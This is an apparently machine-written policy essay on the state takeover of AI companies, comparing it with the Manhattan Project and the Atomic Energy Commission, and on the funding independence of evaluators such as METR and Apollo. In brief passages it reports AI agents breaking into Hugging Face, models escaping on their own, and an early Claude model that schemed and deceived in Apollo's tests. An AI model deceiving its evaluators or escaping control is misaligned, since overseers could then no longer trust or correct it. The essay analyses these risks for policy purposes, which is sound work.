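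Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist than American ones. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in public and then sue it, with support from former judges and military officers. A Chinese company that did the same would take an enormous risk and could not count on an independent court.

### What each step does to safety staff

Reporting duties change little for most researchers, although some may write down fewer of their doubts if they expect officials to read them. Researchers who help with classified government testing need a security clearance, for which investigators examine their foreign contacts, debts and drug use. They must then keep the same secrets as government testers, even from a manager without a clearance.

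Clearances also give the state a way to remove critics. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory. He had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the commission's hearing examined that advice as well as his past links to communists. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, courts have rarely been willing to review the reasons for refusing or withdrawing a clearance.

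Export controls affect foreign staff most, so a strict rule could suddenly split a safety team. On 12 June Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use the company's two strongest models, so any who worked on the safety of those models presumably had to stop. An American who deliberately shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague, even in the same office, can face up to 20 years in prison. Ordinary export rules exempt permanent residents, but many researchers are on temporary visas. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, about as many had taken their first degree in China as in the United States.

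A priority order binds the company but doesn't force its employees to work, so a researcher who objects can resign, but can no longer rely on the employer to refuse the work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may affect safety researchers more directly, because it treats training a model to refuse a task as manipulating the product. A company that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to ask its safety team to train models to refuse less often, even in some cases where a refusal might prevent an accident.

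Employees can still object in public at this stage. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. They took some risk with their employers. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban and stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. If the government owned shares in their companies, managers might be even less happy to see staff criticise it, and employees who also owned shares would have to consider how a quarrel with such a powerful co-owner might hurt them.

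Under full state control, researchers would work for the government or one of its contractors. Federal employees cannot legally strike. People with access to secrets usually have to submit their writing for review, often for the rest of their lives. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without the agency's permission. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from it.

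People could still leave, but they might not be allowed to explain why. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. By his own account, he had to agree not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues at Los Alamos, who heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

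## Whether nationalisation would make advanced AI safer

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe would accept such restrictions on researchers because they trust private companies even less than the state. Their opponents expect a government to build the same dangerous systems with fewer people able to object.

### The people who want a takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for government control in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He thought the AI companies might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

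His main reasons were security and the chain of command. He thought a company could not keep out Chinese spies without the intelligence agencies' help. He also objected to unelected chief executives controlling something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and trusted the courts, the constitution and military tradition more than any board an AI company might set up. He doubted that regulation could keep up with a crisis that changed every week. He was confident that start-ups would do worse than a government project, but not that the government project would be competent.

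So far, the government has gained a lot of influence over AI companies without merging them. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than his forecasts about politics. Dubach notes that looser export controls and commercial deals don't fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want nationalisation for almost the opposite purpose. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that if investors lose faith in the two companies, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and run their data centres like a water or electricity utility. The laboratories would pay civil service salaries, make AI as useful as possible and stop pursuing AGI. Investors have not lost faith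 yet, but a crash would make the companies much cheaper to buy.

Others on the left care most about who makes the decisions. Ackerman attacks Anthropic for a proposal that he reads as allowing a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people before regulators block it. The attack is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal. But he has a point that a company should not choose the threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for 50% public ownership would also let the government block decisions that could harm Americans, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

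A government could take over an AI company to reach superintelligence sooner or to stop the company's work on it. People who campaign for nationalisation cannot be sure which they will get, because whoever is in power will decide.

### Whether a merger would reduce racing

A single national project would have no domestic competitor to beat. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to expect only a modest benefit from this. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some good effects, such as leading companies to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible.

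The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and 12 months ahead of the best Chinese developer. It can pause for two months before anyone catches up. The table shows how a merger might change that margin.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Lead over the nearest rival |
|---|---|
| The American companies stay separate | 2 months |
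| They merge, and pooling their chips gains 3 months | 15 months |
| Bureaucracy then costs the project 4 months | 11 months |
| China responds with its own crash programme and gains 10 months | 1 month |

In the last case, the merged project has less time for safety than the leading company had on its own. The merger increases the margin only if bureaucracy and China's response together use up less than 13 months. The merger could also increase the enmity between the two countries, and in the race model by Armstrong et al., greater enmity leads to weaker precautions. A law that imposed the same waiting period on both American companies would remove much of the competitive pressure between them, and might alarm China less.

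China might also attack a nationalised project, as well as speeding up its own work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival would have reason to attack any project that seemed close to giving one country lasting dominance. The rival would be in danger, along with everyone else, if the project lost control of its AI, and would be at the other country's mercy if it didn't. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang now leads AI development at Meta.

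*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how rivals could escalate against a country seeking dominance through AI. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power or cooling, and finally use missiles. Satellites could easily spot a large complex in the desert. Building it underground could take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could still reach it. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and suggests that the threat of sabotage could keep every country from trying to dominate the others.

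This prediction is uncertain. Bombing an American data centre could start a nuclear war, so China would need to be very sure that superintelligence was close before attacking. Barnett and Scher point out that the stalemate holds only while each side can see the other's progress and interfere with it, and both conditions could change. A private company close to superintelligence would frighten China too, but nationalisation would make it harder for Washington to claim the project was only a business. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that if the United States treats AI mainly as an advantage to keep from China, Beijing will see every tie between a company and the government as part of a plan to contain it.

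A merger would reduce racing overall if rivals believed that Washington would not use the project against them, or if they were too far behind to respond. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States could persuade other countries by offering them a share of the peaceful benefits, but they would have to trust that offer while the United States was gaining the power to go back on it.

### Whether the state would protect models better

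The case for government help with security is strong. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the research organisation RAND which found that, without such help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. But an intelligence agency can help a company that the government doesn't own. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government could not protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

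A single project would have fewer systems to defend than the separate companies do, but probably more staff and buildings than any one of them has now. If a crash programme hired enough people, it could have more weak points than all the companies together. It would also be an extremely valuable target for spies.

The Manhattan Project had strict secrecy and the army's protection, but two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, still gave the Soviet Union details of its plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied that design. The US National Security Agency later lost some of its own hacking tools, and attackers used one in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A stolen AI model could be worse in one respect, because a thief with enough chips could run it almost immediately, whereas Soviet engineers needed years to produce the plutonium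 for their bomb.

Better protection against theft also would not stop a model from escaping on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without help from a foreign spy.

Perfect secrecy could make a project more dangerous. Barnett and Scher note that deterrence through sabotage requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. Aschenbrenner's locked site would deny China information that might reassure it. Outside inspection could provide that information more safely, but only if the government let inspectors in.

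### Whether voters would have more control

Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI. Aschenbrenner also argues that democracies do not give private companies nuclear weapons as a check on the government's. It would indeed be strange to regard several unelected executives with enormous power as a democratic safeguard.

But one of his own assumptions weakens this argument. He worries that an executive could use superintelligence to seize power without employees' help, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. He trusts the state partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. AI could replace soldiers and officials too, and a system trained to obey the president would not refuse such orders.

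Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. With a single project, fewer independent experts could discover that someone had secretly trained a model to serve one person or faction. The rest of society would probably have weaker AI, because no competitor would force the project to sell its best models. The government could promise to share access, but it could break that promise more easily than a company could ignore its competitors.

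Opponents on the right have similar fears. David Sacks warned in June that a government AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour, as Ma reports. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that the proposals fit a long pattern in which every major technological revolution leads to demands for political control. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such demands, but AI could still be more dangerous than earlier technologies.

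State ownership makes a project more accountable only if people outside the executive branch know what it is doing and can stop it. Most members of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. In December 1949 the government's plutonium plant at Hanford released radioactive iodine so that the military could test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind did not find out until 1986.

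### Whether officials would be more careful

A government project would not need to release a model to please investors. It could use some of its lead to work on safety, which Aschenbrenner thinks competing companies would find difficult. An official who saw no need to race could cancel the next training run, and would have only one project to stop.

But a government that takes over companies to beat China would be embarrassed to stop while China was catching up. Forethought thinks this could make a pause less likely when it matters most, even if the lead were larger. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises him for thinking too little about a pause and being too pessimistic about international cooperation. Military demands could also displace safety work. The Pentagon and Anthropic have already had a dispute about removing the company's restrictions.

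Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly set the acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the danger below that. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with a race for superintelligence, in which they fear officials might accept a risk of more than one in ten to avoid losing to an enemy.

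The Manhattan Project's physicists calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, which shows that a secret military project can take an extreme risk seriously. But they had equations they trusted, whereas nobody can yet calculate the chance that a superintelligent system will escape control. When the evidence is ambiguous, decisions depend much more on the attitudes of the people in charge.

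Some of the most careful people might also refuse to work on a nationalised project. Schneier and Sanders accept that researchers who dislike civil service pay can leave, and Hendrycks and his co-authors note that many of the top researchers such a project would need are Chinese nationals. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about China, where a nationalised company could lose its best people and fall behind despite having plenty of chips. Advocates who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome these departures, but safety researchers can leave too, and capability researchers might join a foreign rival.

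### The atomic scientists' access and influence

The Manhattan Project's scientists knew about the bomb years before almost anyone else, but they had little say in its use. On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, completed a report for the secretary of war. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons.

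A government committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. It asked four senior scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, to consider alternatives. On 16 June they answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions.

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start atomic research, then organised a petition. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and it reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who held it until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it. The army kept it secret for years after the war.

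The scientists did not all agree with Szilard. In a poll of 150 of them at Chicago that July, 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26% chose a demonstration in the United States, and 15% chose whatever use would be most effective militarily. Historians still disagree about whether a demonstration would have worked. But the president could have considered these arguments and rejected them, whereas a dissenting petition had to go through the head of the project it questioned.

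The scientists' public campaign for civilian control after the war had more success, but the government could still reject their formal advice. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

A researcher who joins a national AI project to influence how the government uses the result should expect the same difficulty. Szilard had expertise, seniority and a place in the Manhattan Project, but the government was not obliged to answer him.

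### The commission that promoted what it regulated

The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had to encourage private nuclear power and regulate its safety. Its success partly depended on companies building reactors, so news of safety problems hurt the commission too.

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When scientists updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s, their worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the update until 1973, after critics threatened to sue. It could argue that such an accident was extremely unlikely and that the number would mislead people. An independent regulator could have published the number with that explanation.

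Private reactors at least needed public licences. At hearings that began in 1972, outside critics questioned reactors' emergency cooling systems and revealed that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts also doubted them. People living near Hanford had no such hearing, because the government owned the plant and its work was secret. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and created a separate body to regulate civilian reactors.

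A government that owned an AI company and tested its models would be in the same position, and the US government has already begun to combine similar roles in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the June 2026 executive order for letting the National Security Agency's director both set the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside has to check the result. The federation is familiar with this problem because atomic scientists founded it in 1945.

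### Alternatives to private or national ownership

A licensing regulator with the blocking power Amodei proposes could stop dangerous training without owning the company. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders now want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. Licensing would separate the builder from the inspector, as Congress eventually did for nuclear power. The regulator would still need its own experts to avoid capture, and the money to pay them.

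A government could also hold a golden share that gave it a veto when public safety was threatened, an idea Kim mentions. That would be cheaper than buying a company, but it would help only if officials learned of the danger in time and were willing to use the veto.

An international project might frighten other countries less than an American one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a temporary project led by a coalition of democracies, with large benefits for countries outside it and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. China would still be outside, so it might respond much as it would to an American project. Including China would be harder. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own the most dangerous atomic facilities, but it wanted to keep its bombs until controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the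 plan failed.

Barnett and Scher prefer a halt. They want governments to start by building an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to monitor advanced chips and stop dangerous work. Their ratings of four possible futures are below.

| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
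| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements come from two people whose employer campaigns for a halt. They rate how dangerous each future would be, not how likely governments are to achieve it, and they admit that a halt would be difficult. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a halt would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Developing ways to check chips beforehand would help with the suspicion, but armed forces would still want the capabilities.

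A halt and a national project would also require some of the same powers, since a government has to know where the large data centres are before it can close them or take them over. Advocates who help create those powers should therefore care a great deal about limits on how governments use them.

### What to ask for before a takeover

Forethought concludes that the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters more than the number of projects. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but recommends safeguards in case it does. Advocates can also recommend safeguards without taking a position on centralisation. It is best to start early, because companies will have much less power to insist on conditions during an emergency.

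Civilian control should involve more than a civilian in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what they are allowed to do. The hydrogen bomb decision shows why advice alone is not enough. But a board that could block the president indefinitely would be hard to defend in a democracy. Congress might instead let the board impose a delay of several months that only a vote of both houses could cut short.

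The inspectors should report to Congress and should not work for the project or the agency that runs it. They should have the right to bring in outside scientists with security clearances. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's technical teams to report dangers at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The thresholds for reporting should be well below those for stopping, so that leaders have time to act.

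Staff also need a way to raise concerns without going through their own managers, which Szilard had to do. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel that must resolve complaints rather than just record them, with a representative who speaks for employees so they can stay anonymous. For emergencies, she points to a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

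The project should publish its safety findings unless it can show the inspectors that a particular detail would help someone build or misuse a dangerous model. Any secrecy should end after a fixed period unless the inspectors renew it. Publication would let critics find mistakes, as they did with reactor cooling, and would let other countries use the safeguards. It would also give rivals some evidence of what the project was doing, though probably not enough to reassure them without inspections of their own.

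Congress should write the limits on use into law, such as bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on helping a politician stay in office illegally, because a company's contract is a weak safeguard, as Anthropic discovered. The law should also require the project to train its models to refuse illegal orders, since the models may one day replace people who would have refused them. Inspectors would have to test whether the models refuse such orders and whether they have hidden loyalties to any person or party.

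Forethought suggests further limiting the project's power by requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. The project would train and test the base models, and the companies would adapt them and compete to sell access. This would keep some power outside the government, but it would also spread strong models more widely, so the project would need to withhold any that were too dangerous to share.

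A law nationalising AI companies should specify when government control ends. In 1918 Congress required the government to return the railways within 21 months of the peace treaty. A date for AI would be harder to choose, because nobody can say in advance when the danger will have passed. Congress could set a short term and make the government ask for each extension in public.

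## Rules that protect independence

Those safeguards would need an act of Congress. Organisations that deal with AI companies today have to write their own rules about whose money they take, whom they employ and what they may publish. METR and Apollo Research have tested models from some of the same companies but have opposite policies on charging for it.

### METR's refusal and Apollo's fee

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Philanthropists pay for most of its work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $17 million from a group of donors, its first large institutional grant. METR also gets some money from governments, including support from AISI and a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office on loss of control.

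METR's rule on donations used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, it was open to gifts from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. A group close to that limit could lose nearly half its budget by offending a few companies' staff. The stricter rule also keeps METR from taking any of the wealth that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away.

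METR exists to judge companies' safety claims, which is pointless if readers don't trust its judgments. In a test that Bak-Coleman quotes from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down each potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

The policy has not stopped METR from criticising a company that gives it free access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about use of the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its size, questions and framing. Five months later Anthropic gave METR wider access than it gave any other evaluator, so the criticism evidently did not ruin the relationship.

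METR's access to AI companies also limits what its staff can say. Its confidentiality rules let staff comment on AI companies only from public information. Outside official statements, staff should also avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a particular ability. METR needs rules like these because it has promised to keep secrets, but they also mean that people who have seen inside several companies can't simply tell a legislator which one worries them most.

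A ban on company money also fails to cover other funders with a conflict of interest. On its website, METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backer Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic. AISI also helps to pay METR's salaries, so METR will be judging one of its own funders if it reviews AISI's cybersecurity incident as planned.

METR has to hire people AI companies also want, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. In the fundraising post, METR said the companies' rapidly rising pay limited its recruiting. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, more recently told Business Insider the problem was talent, not money. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Paying all 35 that much would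 cost about $17.6 million a year, and METR has since secured commitments of around $71 million. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies. But a nonprofit has no shares to offer, and for someone who joined Anthropic early, the shares may be worth far more than the salary.

According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay market rates. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. It also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

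Apollo hopes evaluation will become an established industry, and thinks evaluators should receive fair pay at least until there is a better arrangement. A good argument for fair pay is that when METR assesses Anthropic without charge, philanthropists are paying for a safety check the company could easily afford. The ban on other grants is also sensible, because without it a company could pay an ordinary fee for the evaluation and then reward a favorable report with a gift.

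Apollo's rules do not address an evaluator's hope of winning another contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that an assessor might come to rely on regular work from a single company. The rule on financial interests also excludes researchers only from evaluations of companies in which they have a stake. A researcher with Anthropic shares would have to sit out an evaluation of Anthropic, but could work on one of OpenAI, whose failures might benefit Anthropic.

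Even so, Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 after its tests found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates. One case can't show how Apollo would behave if a large client threatened to leave, but other industries have decades of experience with assessors in that position.

### When the company chooses and pays its assessor

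Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to buy the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

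Ratings of mortgage securities failed much more badly. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous. An agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. The US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

Apollo's ban on results-based payment would rule out such a fee, but it would not stop a company from shopping around. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a public board would assign rating agencies to some securities. The commission never set up such a system, and issuers still choose their own agencies.

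An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such a system could work. Factories there had to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this at about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central pool achieved alone.

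### Pooled funds

A pooled fund best shields a grantee from any one donor when independent scientists choose the recipients and nobody can tell whose money paid for which grant. Donors can still influence the grants by telling the fund's managers informally what they would like, or by threatening to leave.

Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute in Boston has taken funding from sponsors who often want different answers, which reduces the influence of interests that donors share. About half of its core funding for research on air pollution and health comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and about half comes from makers of vehicles and engines. The sponsors can suggest priorities, but independent scientists choose the studies. A separate committee reviews each study, and the institute publishes the results whether or not they suit the sponsors.

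Its best-known test came after the agency justified strict new limits in 1997 by citing two large American studies that linked fine particles to early death. Industry groups attacked the studies and demanded the data, which contained confidential information about the participants. The researchers instead let a team chosen by the institute reanalyse the data. In 2000 that team largely confirmed the original findings, even though half of the institute's money came from companies that would have preferred the opposite result.

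The institute has also published corrections that were awkward for the regulator. In 2002, scientists working on another of its projects found that the default settings in their statistical software were unsuitable. Changing them lowered the estimated rise in daily deaths for a fixed increase in particle pollution from 0.41% to 0.27%. The institute arranged for other groups to recheck similar studies and published the results.

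Carmakers did much worse when they pooled money without a regulator. In 2014 a research group funded by Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW paid a laboratory in New Mexico to expose ten monkeys to diesel exhaust. The group wanted evidence that modern diesels were clean. Without the scientists' knowledge, Volkswagen supplied a car that it had rigged to pollute less in laboratory tests.

AI companies could copy the Health Effects Institute, but balancing the sponsors might be harder. A government that sees AI as a strategic asset may be as impatient for new models as the companies are. A fund for AI safety research would therefore need a third sponsor with something to lose from accidents, such as an insurer, or a board that neither the companies nor the government could replace.

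### Caps and reserves

A cap limits how much of an organisation's income may come from one funder. A British audit firm, for example, cannot keep a listed company as a client if that company regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's fees. A reserve gives an organisation time to find new money when a funder leaves.

Suppose a research group spends $10 million a year, all of it from donors without ties to AI companies. It employs 40 people at a cost of $250,000 each. It has saved $5 million, enough for six months, and wants to keep at least half of that for emergencies other than a loss of funding. A company then offers it $3 million a year.

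If the group accepts and hires 12 more people, it will spend $13 million a year, 23% of it from the company. If the company stops paying, the group must dismiss those 12 people or find $3 million a year elsewhere. The $2.5 million it can spare from its reserve would replace the company's funding for ten months.

A 10% cap would let the group accept only about $1.1 million, or 10% of the new total of $11.1 million. The group could hire four people with that money. If the money stopped, the spare reserve would cover the loss for 27 months.

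The group could instead ask for all three years' money at the start, under a contract that bars the company from taking it back. Suppose the group receives $9 million, spends $3 million in the first year and then publishes a report that angers the company. It still has $6 million, enough to pay the extra staff for two more years.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Yearly spending | Company's share | Jobs at risk | Time before cuts, using the spare reserve |
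|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | $10 million | 0% | 0 | – |
| $3 million each year | $13 million | 23% | 12 | 10 months |
| 10% cap | $11.1 million | 10% | 4 | 27 months |
| $9 million in advance, dispute after one year | $13 million | 23% | 12 | 34 months |

With yearly payments, a director about to publish a harsh finding has to think about 12 colleagues who may lose their jobs within a year. The cap reduces that number to four, but the group gives up about $1.9 million a year, enough for seven more researchers. Payment in advance lets the group hire everyone and gives it almost three years to adjust. But this protection weakens over time. Three months before the contract ends, only $750,000 remains, and the group will probably be hoping for a renewal. The group could reduce the pressure by hiring the 12 people on three-year contracts and telling them it does not expect to renew.

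The group would be weaker if its other donors decided it no longer needed them. If they cut their gifts by $3 million, the group would still have 40 staff, but the company would be paying for 12 of them. A group should therefore ask its existing donors whether they will keep giving before it accepts company money.

A group can easily get around a 10% cap on income from any one AI company. Four companies could each provide 10%, leaving it dependent on the industry for 40% of its income. Free use of models does not appear in the accounts as a donation, although buying it might be expensive. A cap that covered the whole industry and counted free services at their normal price would be much stronger. But applying the 10% limit to each philanthropist as well would require a group to have at least ten funders, and few AI safety groups have that many large ones.

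### Auditing after Enron

A cap can also fail to protect the people under the most pressure. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 10% cap would not have applied. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it heavily. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after using complicated partnerships to hide its debts.

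Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and makes the lead partner on an audit step down after five years. It puts independent directors, not managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created a board to inspect auditors, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies.

Some of these rules have better evidence than others. Mark DeFond and two colleagues studied struggling American companies from before the law and found that auditors who earned more from other services were about as likely to warn that a company might fail as those who earned less. Consulting fees do not seem to have corrupted auditors in general, though they may have influenced Andersen.

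Inspection seems to have made more difference. Some countries refused to let the American board inspect their auditors, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect reported serious weaknesses in companies' financial controls, and doubts about whether companies would survive, more often than auditors it could not inspect.

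No one inspects AI evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they have no uniform set of rules and much less power than the companies they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a 19-page standard on independence, but evaluators fill in its checklist themselves, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the answers are complete.

### Disclosure, shares and waiting periods

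Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers decide how much to trust a report. Grant investigators at Open Philanthropy must list any family, partners, close friends, mentors and former employers connected to their grants, and update the list every year. The list should help the funder keep investigators out of decisions where their ties might sway them.

Readers may find it harder to use information about a disclosed conflict of interest. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know this and about $24 if they did, perhaps because the warning made exaggeration feel fair. The estimators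 discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the exaggeration.

An evaluator can also disclose too little while answering every question truthfully. Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether their staff work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, but the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere on the same page.

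Rules on shares remove the most obvious financial motive. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the AI publication Transformer, forbids staff to own individual shares in companies Transformer covers, or funds that specialise in AI. They may own broader index funds, though these now include a lot of AI because companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft make up a large part of the market. The rule is harder to apply to someone who has just left a private AI company and cannot yet sell their shares. An evaluator could hire that person but keep them off work on the company and its rivals.

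An organisation can have a similar conflict even if none of its staff own shares. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire now assesses models for OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the work. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company, or to a rival with a competing drug, may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them.

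Waiting periods limit the temptation of a better job at the company under review, which rules on shares cannot do. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. Bak-Coleman finds no equivalent in AEF-1. His examples include Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors to disclose interests from the previous 48 months.

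A four-year waiting period would be too long in AI safety, because someone who left a company last year may know better than anyone where to look for problems. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. A year away from the former employer's models, with full disclosure afterwards, seems more practical. Restricting moves from evaluators to companies is harder, because California, where many of these groups work, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking another job. But an evaluator can require staff to report their first conversation about a job at a company they are assessing, and remove them from the assessment the same day.

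People can still break such rules. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used secret lists of the audits that its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, planned to inspect. Some of the information came from former inspectors whom KPMG had hired, and some from people still working for the board, one of whom was looking for a job at KPMG when he passed it on.

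### Publication, exit and separate organisations

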